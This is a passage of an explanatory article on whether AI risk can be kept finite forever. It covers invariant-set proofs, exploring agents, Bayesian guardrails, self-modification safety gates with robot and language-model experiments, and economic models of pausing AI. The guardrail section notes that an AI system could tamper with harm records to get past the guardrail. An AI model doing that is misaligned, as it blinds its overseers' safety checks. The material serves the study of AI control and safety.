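| 0.40 | Yes | Never fails | 0% |
| 0.50 | Yes | Never fails | 0% |
| 0.51 | No | About 17 billion steps | 100% |
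| 0.60 | No | About 1,400 steps | 100% |

(Each row assumes that x starts at zero and that all pushes up to the limit are equally likely.)

The 0.51 system only delays failure, but it would look safe in testing. More than 99.99% of million-step tests would show no failure, the same result as for the 0.50 system, which never fails. Underestimating the largest push by 2% is enough to give a calculated total risk of 0 when the true total risk is 1.

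### What the theorem assumes

Wu and colleagues also assume that the disturbances are independent and follow the same distribution at every step. Proving safety with a robust invariant set does not require this assumption, because the set protects the system against every possible sequence of permitted disturbances, even if they are unevenly spread, clustered or chosen by an enemy. The assumption matters for proving that a system without such a set must fail. If pushes above 0.5 became rarer fast enough for their probabilities to have a finite sum, the finite-cumulative-hazard condition would hold and the 0.51 system would have some chance of never receiving one.

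The theorem also requires that every disturbance in the permitted set can occur, at least approximately. If a cautious engineer allows for pushes of up to 0.51 when the real ones never exceed 0.45, she will find no robust invariant set even though the system is perfectly safe.

The rule must be known, continuous and the same at every step. Continuity means that a tiny change in the state or the disturbance makes only a tiny change in what happens next. A machine that trips a switch at an exact threshold is not continuous. A system that learns does not follow a fixed rule, unless the description of its state includes everything that learning can change.

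Even when all this holds, someone still has to find the invariant set. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, lists computing such sets for continuous systems as an open problem. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem for systems with polynomial rules, where they need only some invariant set, not the largest. Their nine test systems have at most six dimensions.

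### Disturbances with no maximum size

Engineers often model disturbances with a normal distribution, which allows them to be of any size. If such noise is simply added to the state at each step and the safe region is bounded, the system is certain to fail eventually. Mathiesen and colleagues call this result trivial, because the chance that a single disturbance moves the system out of the safe region never falls below some fixed positive minimum, whichever safe state it is in.

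A failure that is certain to happen eventually can still be too far off to matter. If the pushes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, x has to move more than eight of its own standard deviations from zero to leave the safe region. On average this takes about 2 × 10^17 steps, or nearly 7 billion years at one step a second. But this figure depends on the normal distribution being accurate for pushes far larger than any an engineer is likely to have observed. If the real pushes are occasionally much larger than the distribution predicts, the wait could be short.

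Tkachev and Abate show that the opposite conclusion, permanent safety, is just as sensitive to small errors. Any model that stays safe for ever becomes certain to fail if each step carries a probability δ, however small, of a random jump that sometimes lands outside the safe region. If δ is one in a trillion, no realistic amount of data could distinguish the model with jumps from the one without. They conclude that measurements alone cannot establish that an invariant set exists, and that some knowledge of how the system works is also needed. Wu and colleagues' method has the same limitation, because it uses samples to estimate the chance of reaching the invariant set but takes the limit on the disturbances as given.

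### The gambler's way out

A system can survive for ever without a robust invariant set if its safe region is unbounded. In the standard example, the gambler's ruin, a gambler bets one unit per round, wins each round with probability p, and plays until she has nothing left. Any fortune above zero is safe, so the safe region has no upper limit. A long enough run of losses would ruin her however rich she is, so no robust invariant set exists.

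Columbia University's *Gambler’s Ruin Problem*, a set of lecture notes, derives her chance of ever being ruined. If p is above 0.5 and she starts with i units, the chance is

((1 − p)/p)^i

A gambler who starts with 10 units and bets one unit per round at even money, with a 55% chance of winning each round, has a (0.45/0.55)^10, or about 13%, chance of ever going broke. If the chance of winning is 50% or lower, a gambler who keeps playing is certain to go broke eventually.

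The formula is also a barrier certificate. Let r = 0.45/0.55. A fortune of i units has the danger score r^i, which equals 1 at ruin. The expected score after one round is 0.55 × r^(i+1) + 0.45 × r^(i−1), which equals r^i. Because the expected score never rises, the chance of ever reaching ruin is at most r^i by Ville's inequality, and in this case it is exactly r^i.

She survives because her fortune grows on average. As it grows, it takes a longer run of losses to ruin her, and the chance of ruin at each step falls fast enough that these chances add up to a finite total.

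Depending on the odds, extra capital either lowers the total risk of ruin or only delays it. If a gambler has a 55% chance of winning each round, doubling the capital from 10 units to 20 cuts the risk of ever being ruined from 13% to 1.8%. At 50%, a gambler with 10 units has about an 8% chance of lasting 10,000 rounds, and one with 100 units has about a 68% chance, but both will eventually be ruined.

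Favourable odds do not prevent eventual ruin if the fortune cannot grow past a limit. Columbia University's notes apply the same mathematics to an insurer that earns one unit a day and sometimes has to pay a claim of two. Suppose that it makes a net gain on 55% of days, starts with 10 units, and pays its shareholders everything above 50. A run of 50 losing days would ruin it from any position, and such a run must eventually happen, so ruin is certain. The average time to ruin is about 1.1 million days. If the insurer kept its profits instead, it would have an 87% chance of lasting for ever.

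### What a claim about AI would have to specify

To prove in this way that an AI system will stay under human control for ever, somebody would have to define a state, a safe region, a rule and a limit on the disturbances.

The state would have to cover the model's weights (the numbers set in training), its memory, its access to other computers, and the people and institutions that oversee it. The safe region would be all the states in which people can still correct the system or shut it down. Nobody can yet describe that region precisely enough for a proof, partly because nobody can work out from a model's weights how it will behave in every situation.

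For a language model, the disturbances would include users' requests, documents it reads, attacks, hardware faults and operators' mistakes. The model reads a limited number of symbols from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible text inputs is finite. But a robust invariant set would have to hold against every one of them, including every attack anyone could write. Nobody has a complete list of the possible forms of sabotage, political pressure or undiscovered chip flaws, let alone a limit on them.

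Engineers know only part of the rule. They can state exactly how a network computes its output from its input, but not how people, companies and other AI systems will respond to that output. Training also changes the network, and whether proofs can cover those changes is a separate problem.

These gaps also prevent a proof that loss of control is certain. Such a proof would have to show that no robust invariant set exists and that disturbances keep occurring with the same probabilities. But those probabilities are likely to change in both directions, because attackers learn from their failures and defenders fix weaknesses.

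Narrower claims are easier to specify. An engineer can define the safe region exactly for the claim that a program on an isolated computer never sends data to the internet. She still has to assume a limit on the disturbances, for example that nobody plugs in a network cable.

A gambler with favourable odds may never go broke, because his capital can grow without limit. To show that AI could stay safe in the same way, someone would have to define a margin of safety that can also grow without limit, and show that it grows on average. Nobody has defined such a margin for AI, so we can't tell whether the odds are favourable.

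## Can an AI system that keeps learning or changing itself be proved safe without limit?

Mathematicians have designed learning agents whose total risk of causing a catastrophe stays below any chosen level, however long they run. But no computer could run these agents in a realistic world, and the proofs assume that a correct description of the world is already among the agent's hypotheses. Similar proofs exist for AI systems that change their own parameters, but those proofs cover only small changes and narrowly defined kinds of safety.

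A robust invariant set relies on a fixed rule, which a learning system does not have. Such a system may also have to find out which actions are dangerous without trying them.

### Why exploring for ever is dangerous

In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") chooses actions and receives a numerical reward after each one. It has to explore, because it can't know in advance which actions bring the highest rewards. Most of the theory assumes that the agent can recover from every mistake.

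Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption. They studied "asymptotically optimal" agents, meaning that in any world a computer could simulate, the agent's prospects eventually become as good as the best available from its current position. This is a low standard, because even an agent stuck in a trap meets it when nothing better is possible from inside the trap. Even so, they proved that such an agent will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or "incapacitated".

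The first step is to show that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has tried some sequence of actions ten times in a situation that keeps coming up, and never tries it again. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which an eleventh try would bring the maximum reward for ever. In that world, the agent would miss out for ever and so would not be asymptotically optimal. The definition requires optimality in every computable world, so the agent has to make the eleventh try. The same argument applies after any number of tries, so it makes infinitely many. (The proof assumes that the real world doesn't already give the agent near-maximum rewards for ever, since it could then stop exploring.)

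Suppose that one of these sequences has at least a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent each time. Infinitely many tries would make destruction certain, so the agent can survive only if it eventually stops getting the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of this opportunity incapacitation because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

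The proof applies to any event that the agent keeps having a chance to cause, including the deaths of the people around it, and not just to the agent's own destruction. The theorem covers unlimited time and gives no estimate of when the catastrophe will happen.

Designers can avoid this fate by putting the catastrophe out of the agent's reach. A chess program, for example, can't destroy itself with any move, yet it isn't incapacitated. Designers can also stop demanding optimality in every possible world. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its expected reward over all computable worlds, may stop exploring on its own. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always earns half a point. The other either earns nothing until some unknown step and a full point from then on, or never earns anything. The agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely. If it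 tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action never earns anything rises to 102 in 103. The agent then expects to lose more reward than it would gain by trying again, so it stops exploring and will never find out if the action starts to earn points at step 1,000.

An agent that explores less may still make a fatal choice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one of two unfamiliar actions leads to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever. The agent cannot tell which is which without outside information.

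### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that gets this information from a mentor, who may be a person or a program already known to be safe. The agent has a list of possible worlds and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. Before acting, it takes the most probable worlds until they cover a fixed share β of the total probability, say 99%. It judges each plan by its expected reward in whichever of these worlds is worst for that plan, and picks the plan that scores highest. Sometimes it lets the mentor choose instead, mostly when the mentor seems likely to do much better.

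If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if its designers can't define the event. This is useful for preventing irreversible catastrophes, which are always unprecedented.

The reason is that, for any catastrophe that has not happened yet, the agent's list of possible worlds contains both the true world and a twin that is identical until the catastrophe and gives no reward afterwards. No evidence can distinguish the two before the catastrophe, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. As long as the agent still considers the twin, any action that causes the catastrophe has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore picks a different action, or calls the mentor if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

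The twin could drop out only if misleading evidence pushed the probability of the true world, and therefore of its twin, close to zero. The inequality that limits lifetime risk in barrier certificates also limits the chance of this ever happening. The probability that the agent ever causes the catastrophe is at most

(1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the probability that the agent gave the true world at the start, and c is the twin's starting probability divided by w. This limits the total risk, so it promises far more than a delay. But it can require extreme pessimism. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping the total risk below 1% requires a β within 10^(−11) of 1.

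Nobody could calculate this limit in practice, because nobody knows which world on the list is the true one. Designers can only say that some β close enough to 1 would be safe. Letting the mentor choose the first few thousand actions helps, because the evidence from them should raise the probability of the true world before the agent takes over.

The guarantee also requires the true world to be on the list. This is a mild assumption if the list includes every world that a computer could simulate, but then no computer could do the calculations. A shorter list makes the calculations possible, but it also makes it doubtful that the true world is on the list. The guarantee further requires that a program with limited time and memory be able to work out from the agent's history whether an action brings on the catastrophe.

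The guarantee does not cover catastrophes caused by the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of calling the mentor tends to zero over time, but chances that tend to zero can still add up to infinity. If they do, a mentor with a small, fixed chance of a fatal mistake on each call could make catastrophe certain.

### A limit on the risk of each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar kind of pessimism in a separate guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes. The guardrail starts with a list of theories about the world, keeps those that are plausible enough given the evidence, and finds the highest probability of harm under any of them. It blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit.

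The designers choose how confident they want to be in the guardrail, for example 99%. If the true theory is on the list and the guardrail keeps enough theories, there is at least a 99% chance that its figure is never too low. This holds even if the kind of data it receives changes over time. But the guardrail may have to keep a great many theories. If the true theory started with a probability of one in a million, the guardrail would have to keep theories with as little as a hundred-millionth of the combined probability of those ranked above them.

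Although the 99% applies to all time, the guardrail limits the risk of harm only for each action separately. If it allows any action with a risk of up to 10%, the system may run a 10% risk at every step. Bengio and colleagues calculate that this gives a 93% chance of harm over 25 steps.

The total risk stays low only if the risk limits for each action shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If the limit starts at 0.5% and halves at every step, the limits add up to 1%. Including the 1% chance that the guardrail's figures are ever too low brings the total risk to at most 2%. But as the limits shrink, the guardrail may soon reject every action, and the system would then be safe because it does nothing.

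Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls each. Guardrails that kept many theories rejected almost every pull, so the machine rarely exploded but paid out little. Guardrails that kept few theories allowed frequent explosions and usually underestimated the risk of pulls whose true risk was 50%. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per pull.

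The guardrail also depends on accurate records of harm. While the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish a theory that predicts harm from one that predicts only recorded harm. An AI system could exploit this by tampering with the records. A guardrail that keeps both theories can block such tampering, provided tampering is harm under the true theory.

### Asking for help

Newer research does not rely on a list of possible worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) examines when a learning agent can provably avoid irreparable harm, and proposes that the agent ask a mentor for help. Plaut and colleagues extended this approach to agents that must also earn rewards. Their agent asks the mentor what to do when its situation is too different from those it has asked about before, and otherwise acts on its own.

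The main assumption is that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a mentor. The agent must also be able to measure how similar two situations are, which is hard when they are as complicated as medical cases.

The guarantee covers a finite period of T steps, where T is fixed in advance. Over that period, the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as if it had followed the mentor at every step. Setting a larger T makes the agent more cautious, and the gap shrinks to zero as T grows, but the risk still adds up over the course of any one run.

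The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, the gap is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, cutting the gap to a tenth requires a period 10^22 times as long. The same formula suggests that such an agent would ask for help on roughly half of its first million steps.

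The agent can run forever if it works in stages, each twice as long as the last. The risks added by the stages then have a finite sum, so the agent adds only a finite amount to the mentor's cumulative hazard. But if following the mentor at every step has a hazard floor, the guarantee allows the agent to have one too.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent do nothing when unsure, which he assumes is always safe. The agent starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs. He proves that if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn which actions are worth taking.

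### A gate for self-modification

AI systems may also change their own parameters, the numbers that determine their behaviour. One safeguard is a gate that checks each proposed change and accepts or rejects it. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asked whether a gate can keep a system safe through an unlimited number of changes without stopping it from improving.

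Let δ_n be the probability that the gate accepts the n-th change if the change is unsafe, and a_n the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens requires two things of the gate:

- The error rates δ_1 + δ_2 + δ_3 + … have a finite sum. This gives the system some chance of never accepting an unsafe change, as long as no δ_n equals 1.
- The acceptance rates a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + … have an infinite sum. This rules out a gate that becomes safe by rejecting everything.

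Most gates in use today are classifiers, which measure some features of a change and label it "safe" or "unsafe". Scrivens assumes that any range of features found among safe changes also occurs among unsafe ones. The proof has four steps.

1. Let A be the set of features that the gate accepts. The error rate δ is the share of unsafe changes in A, and the acceptance rate a is the share of safe changes in A.
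2. Let R be the likelihood ratio, which tells us how many times more common a feature is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. We can get a by adding up R over the unsafe changes in A, each weighted by its probability.
3. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, then gives a ≤ C·δ^β. Here β = 1 − 1/α for some number α above 1. The constant C is the average of R^α over all unsafe changes, raised to the power 1/α. It depends on how much the two kinds overlap, not on the gate.
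4. Suppose that the error rates shrink as a power law, δ_n = c/n^p, with p above 1 so that their sum is finite. The acceptance rate a_n is then at most a constant divided by n^(pβ). If α is greater than p/(p − 1), the exponent pβ is above 1, so the acceptance rates have a finite sum too.

For example, suppose the error rate falls as 1/n². With α = 3, β is 2/3, so the acceptance rate must fall at least as fast as 1/n^(4/3), which has a finite sum. The proof requires the average of R^α to be finite, which it is for overlapping bell curves. The gate meets the first condition but fails the second, because it can be expected to accept only a finite number of improvements, however long the system runs.

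### The slow exception and the ceiling

The proof doesn't cover every sequence of error rates with a finite sum. For example, 1/(n·(ln n)²) has a finite sum but shrinks more slowly than any power law that does. Scrivens acknowledges that for such a sequence, the best possible classifier may meet both conditions.

If the features follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, the sum of the acceptance rates is infinite, because the best classifier's acceptance rate is larger than its error rate by a factor that eventually grows faster than any power of ln n. In theory, then, a classifier can stay safe and useful forever.

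It would be extremely slow, though. Scrivens calculated the most utility that any classifier could achieve over N proposed changes if its error rates can add up to at most B. One unit of utility is one accepted safe change, assuming that every proposal is safe. The best strategy spreads the errors evenly, which gives a ceiling of N times the best acceptance rate possible at an error rate of B/N.

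Suppose the two bell curves are one standard deviation apart. With a million proposals and a budget of 1, the gate may accept one unsafe change in a million. The best classifier then accepts about 87 safe changes in a million, so its ceiling is about 87 units. A verifier that proves changes safe and accepts half of the safe ones would reach 500,000 units.

If every proposal were unsafe, a budget of 1 would allow a 63% chance of accepting at least one. The table therefore also gives the ceilings for a budget of 0.01, which keeps that chance below 1%.

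| Proposed changes | Classifier, budget 1 | Classifier, budget 0.01 | Verifier accepting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.3 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 0.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 2.0 | 500,000 |

These ceilings apply no matter how the classifier spreads its errors, but they depend on the bell curves and the distance between them. In three of Scrivens's robot simulations, the curves were only 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations apart. At a distance of 0.09, the ceiling for a million proposals is below two units even with a budget of 1.

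### How a verifier escapes

A sound verifier accepts a change only when it can prove that the result is safe, so its error rate is zero. In Scrivens's example, the initial controller steers a simulated robot around obstacles, and a full set of test runs shows that the robot's path stays at least a distance m from every obstacle. The verifier also needs a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how far the path can shift per unit of change in the controller's parameters. If the parameters move by less than m/L, the path moves by less than m, so the robot can't hit an obstacle.

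The verifier therefore accepts any change that keeps the parameters within a ball of radius m/L around the starting point. As long as the gate works, the system never leaves the ball, so the ball acts much like a robust invariant set.

Scrivens concludes that safety gates should use verification and not classification, but the proof relies on a different distinction. The ball verifier also sorts changes into two groups, only by their distance from the starting point. The theorem doesn't apply to it because the ball contains no unsafe changes, which breaks the assumption of overlap. Nor would the theorem apply to a classifier that learned to accept only changes in such a region. A gate needs a region that contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, and a good reason, such as a proof, to believe that it contains no unsafe ones.

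Meeting the second condition also doesn't guarantee unlimited improvement. A verifier can accept infinitely many changes while the system stays within the same tiny ball. To go further, the system has to stop near the edge, run the full safety check again and draw a new ball around its new position, which Scrivens calls "ball chaining". Unless these checks are perfect, their error probabilities must also add up to a finite total.

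### The robot experiments

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 classifiers on a robot controller with 240 parameters, and all of them failed. One that was trained only once accepted 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another, retrained every 50 steps, rejected every change after step 42. A deep neural network that classified its training examples perfectly still had error rates that added up to more than 50 over 200 test steps.

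On the same controller, the ball verifier accepted all 500 changes, and all were safe, but the changes were about 30 times smaller than the smallest the classifiers had faced. A gate that accepted every change without checking would have scored just as well. When Scrivens tested the verifier on changes as large as those the classifiers had faced, it accepted none in 200 steps, and its calculated acceptance rate is below one in a million. At that rate, its expected score after a million proposals would be less than one unit, not 500,000.

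Small changes can still add up if they are well chosen. By following the direction of steepest improvement, the controller improved by about 3% before it neared the edge of its first ball. A chain of ten balls raised the improvement to about 10%, but in the run that Scrivens reports in detail, the safety margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050. Each ball's radius is proportional to the margin, so a shrinking margin can eventually stop progress. In a simulated robot arm, the margin grew along the chain, but when Scrivens added obstacles to the arm's workspace, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001.

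In one of five runs with the obstacles in place, the verifier accepted six unsafe changes out of 400. A correct radius would have made this impossible. Scrivens had estimated the Lipschitz constants for these runs by trying sample changes and adding a safety factor, so the estimate was evidently too low.

For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also derived Lipschitz constants mathematically, which removes this source of error but makes the ball much smaller. For the largest controller, the provable radius was about 0.00003, nearly 800 times smaller than the estimated one.

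### The language-model tests

Scrivens also tried the verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, but changed only a small add-on with 147,456 parameters. A changed model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tried inside the ball were safe, and Scrivens estimates that the gate accepts about 35% of safe changes.

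Fifty successes are weak evidence for an error rate of zero. If 5% of the changes inside the ball were unsafe, a test of 50 would still find none about 8% of the time. The guarantee therefore depends on the Lipschitz constant, which Scrivens estimated from samples and multiplied by five as a safety margin.

The test barely checked that constant. The constant and the measured margin would have given a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the add-on's parameter vector. The successes inside the capped ball are therefore little evidence about whether the ball of radius 97 would have been safe. Outside the capped ball, 8 out of 100 changes were unsafe, all of them more than 3.8 from the centre. If any of these was closer than 97, the constant was too low despite the safety factor.

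The companion experiments used a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Of the 200 training steps, 158 stayed within the current ball and passed without a full check. The other 42 each triggered a check with ten hostile prompts, and the model passed every time. By the end, the model had moved a distance of 234 times the radius of one ball.

Scrivens then repeated the experiment with a stricter check of 50 prompts. The model failed 20 of 49 checks and was unsafe at the end of the run by the experiment's own standard. About as many steps skipped the check as before (75.5% against 79%), which Scrivens takes as a sign that the method works with any safety check. But the similarity doesn't show that those steps were safe. If the radius had been valid and the system had kept only models that passed the check, the run could not have ended with an unsafe model.

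### A proof covers only what it specifies

The gap between the two Qwen checks would remain even if the Lipschitz constant were exact. Even a perfect proof that a model passes ten prompts does not rule out failure on an eleventh. The robot proof covers a fixed list of starting points and targets, so it does not cover a new obstacle. For GPT-2, a model that gave accurate instructions for making a weapon could pass as safe because it predicts text well. Any proof also carries some chance that one of its premises is false.

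Cohen and Hutter don't have to specify the catastrophe because they make the agent wary of everything unprecedented. Their method instead requires the list of possible worlds to include the true one. Scrivens's verifier doesn't need such a list, but somebody has to define exactly what counts as safe. Nobody can yet do that for a claim as broad as "this system will never cause a catastrophe".

### If unsafe proposals become rare

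A gate with a fixed error rate can also keep a system safe for ever, if the system proposes unsafe changes less and less often. In Scrivens's first condition, δ_n is the chance that the gate accepts a change, given that the change is unsafe. The risk at step n is u_n·δ_n, where u_n is the probability that the proposed change is unsafe. The sum of these products, not the sum of δ_n alone, must be finite.

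Suppose the share of unsafe proposals starts at 1% and falls by 2% at every step, like the hazard on the fading curve, so the shares add up to 0.5. A gate that always misses 10% of unsafe changes would then have a cumulative risk of 0.05, or about a 5% chance of ever accepting one. It could keep accepting safe changes at a constant rate forever, so it would be both safe and useful even though its error rates don't have a finite sum.

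In the 240-parameter controller, about 81% of random changes to a safe starting point were unsafe. If the share stayed that high at every step, a gate with any fixed error rate above zero would be certain to accept an unsafe change eventually. A more capable system might propose fewer unsafe changes because it understands their effects better, but it might also learn which ones get past the gate, which would raise the error rate. Scrivens did not test the gates against changes designed to fool them.

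## Does pausing or slowing AI lower the total risk or only postpone it?

Pausing or slowing AI lowers the total risk only if something becomes safer during the delay and stays safer afterwards. In Gan's economic model, a year of safety research before the most dangerous advances can remove most of the risk. But the model uses judgments as inputs and assumes the danger ends once AI reaches a certain level. If even a small constant danger remains after that, catastrophe is certain in the long run.

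### State hazard and step hazard

AI can pose two kinds of hazard. State hazard builds up with the time spent at a given level of capability. For example, each extra month a model is in use is another month in which it may act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes from each advance to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. Gan takes the distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply it to technology in general.

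If safety measures don't improve in the meantime, slowing down only spreads the same advances over more months, which leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard. Suppose that AI advances through ten levels. Each step up adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard, and each month at a level adds 0.005. At one month per level, the cumulative hazard is 0.35 and the probability of catastrophe is 30%. At three months per level, they rise to 0.45 and 36%.

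If safety research cuts both hazards by 10% every month, the risk is 20% for the fast climb and 14% for the slow one. The slow climb is less risky, even though it has more months of danger, because most of its steps come later, when researchers have learned more.

A complete pause stops the step hazard for as long as it lasts, but not the state hazard of the models that already exist.

### What a month of safety research is worth

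Gan's model covers the "takeoff period", the 18 months that full-speed development would take to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. An AI company divides its compute (its chips and data centres) among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. The safety work builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which scales down the hazard of every later model:

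hazard rate = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is how fast capability is rising. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves both hazards.

Gan assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed, which is a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39. Three quarters of this hazard falls in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. The hazard rate climbs from 0.5% a month at the start to 120% a month at the end. (A rate can exceed 100%. At that level, catastrophe would have about a 70% chance of happening within a month.)

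A month's pause lowers cumulative hazard by roughly mA − w, where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead and w is the hazard during the pause. At the start of the takeoff period, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is only 0.002, so the reduction is about 0.12. A pause helps less late in the period, because the existing model is already dangerous (w is higher) and there is less hazard left to reduce (A is lower). With safety research at its usual level, a pause that begins after month 15.9 raises the risk.

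The value of m means that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Gan derived it from an illustrative estimate, not a measurement. The AI Futures Project had suggested, as an example, that strict risk regulation might lower the 75% risk to about 40%. Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to produce the same reduction. The model therefore can't be evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk, because that reduction was one of its inputs.

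The 75% and 18-month figures in the same example are also judgments. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the risk of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%.

### Learning first, then developing

Gan used the model to ask whether a regulator could promise both to limit the monthly hazard and to delay no advance by more than 12 months. Without the limit on delay, a rival country could overtake. In the example, the hazard limit is 4.9% a month for three companies combined.

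1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 282% a month, about 57 times the limit.
2. Cutting a hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If the company spent all its compute on safety, each halving would take 2.9 months. Multiplying its safety compute by 20 in this way makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because returns diminish.
4. The halvings would therefore take at least 17.2 months. Slowing, pausing or reordering the work cannot shorten this.

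The company has 30 months, the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months is too short and no policy can keep both promises.

A policy that Gan calls "learn-then-replay" comes close to this minimum. For 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety and doesn't improve its models. Compute doubles every six months, so by the end of the year the company has four times as much. It can then repeat the original 18-month path using an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months. The company keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The risk of catastrophe is 8% at exactly that productivity and 2% at the assumed productivity.

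The policy relies on lessons from early models applying to later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as capability rises, safety research has to be slightly more productive than Gan assumes, even with all spare compute devoted to it. A method that makes today's models honest might fail on a model that can tell when people are testing it, and the year spent developing the method would then have achieved little more than delay.

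### When safety research achieves little

If safety research does nothing, most ways of slowing down raise the risk. One proposal would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research. Gan's version of it stretches the takeoff period to 30 months and, under that assumption, raises the risk from 75% to about 80%. Another proposal would allow companies to use only older models for AI research. Gan's version of this one raises the risk to about 92%, because it adds the most time near the end, when state hazard is highest.

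Even a limit on the hazard rate can raise the total risk. Suppose that safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, but full-speed development still carries a 75% risk. A company that slows down just enough to stay under the limit then takes 52 months longer and ends up with a total risk of about 95%, because the hazard rate is lower than at full speed but the danger lasts much longer.

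In Gan's model, an early 12-month pause lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if researchers learn nothing during it, which is the one exception to the rule that something has to improve. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. The pause adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard and removes 0.20 from it. This works only if the pause starts before about month 13 and faster advances are no more dangerous per step than slow ones.

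### Lowering the risk without slowing down

Safety research doesn't have to delay AI. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses the same model to compare two sources of extra safety compute, customers and capability research. Taking compute from customers leaves the date of every advance unchanged. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and most of the safety work comes early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. Under the same conditions, a starting risk of 25% falls to 14%.

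This lowers the total risk without postponing any of it. With the same burden on customers, the best rule tested that also slows capability research does less than one percentage point better. Slowing research becomes more useful when customers have already given up so much compute that taking more would burden them heavily.

### Getting everyone to slow down

Companies in a race have little reason to slow down alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each want to arrive first and win most of the market. A catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy all their businesses, but each counts only its own losses when deciding how fast to go. In the model, they race through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the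 risk to 4.1%.

When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan finds that such an agreement would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

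A common rule between countries also needs inspections. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both keep adding computers during a joint pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster either could catch up or pull ahead by breaking the agreement. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive to catch cheating in time, until they cost one of the countries more than the agreement is worth to it. In the paper's example, this happens after 18.9 months. The agreement can last 25.5 months if both countries also commit to matching, verified safety research. Without that commitment, halving the cost of inspections extends it to 31.8 months.

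These dates come from assumed costs and benefits, so they don't predict how long a real treaty would last. They do show that an agreement may end before safety research is finished, which is a reason to use a pause for that research from the first day.

### What if the danger does not end?

In their main results, all four papers count danger only until the end of the takeoff period. Gan's reason is that an AI that outperforms top experts and is still under human control could help make its successors safe. The low risk estimates depend on this assumption, which may be true.

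Suppose instead that a hazard of 0.1% a month remains, perhaps because some developer could build a powerful system without the necessary precautions. Over 50 years, or 600 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.6. For a world that survived the takeoff period, the chance of a catastrophe in those 50 years is 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%.

| Policy | Risk in the takeoff period | Including the next 50 years | Including the next 200 years | Total risk |
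|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 86% | 98% | 100% |
| 12-month pause, ordinary safety research | 40% | 67% | 95% | 100% |
| Learn-then-replay | 8% | 50% | 92% | 100% |
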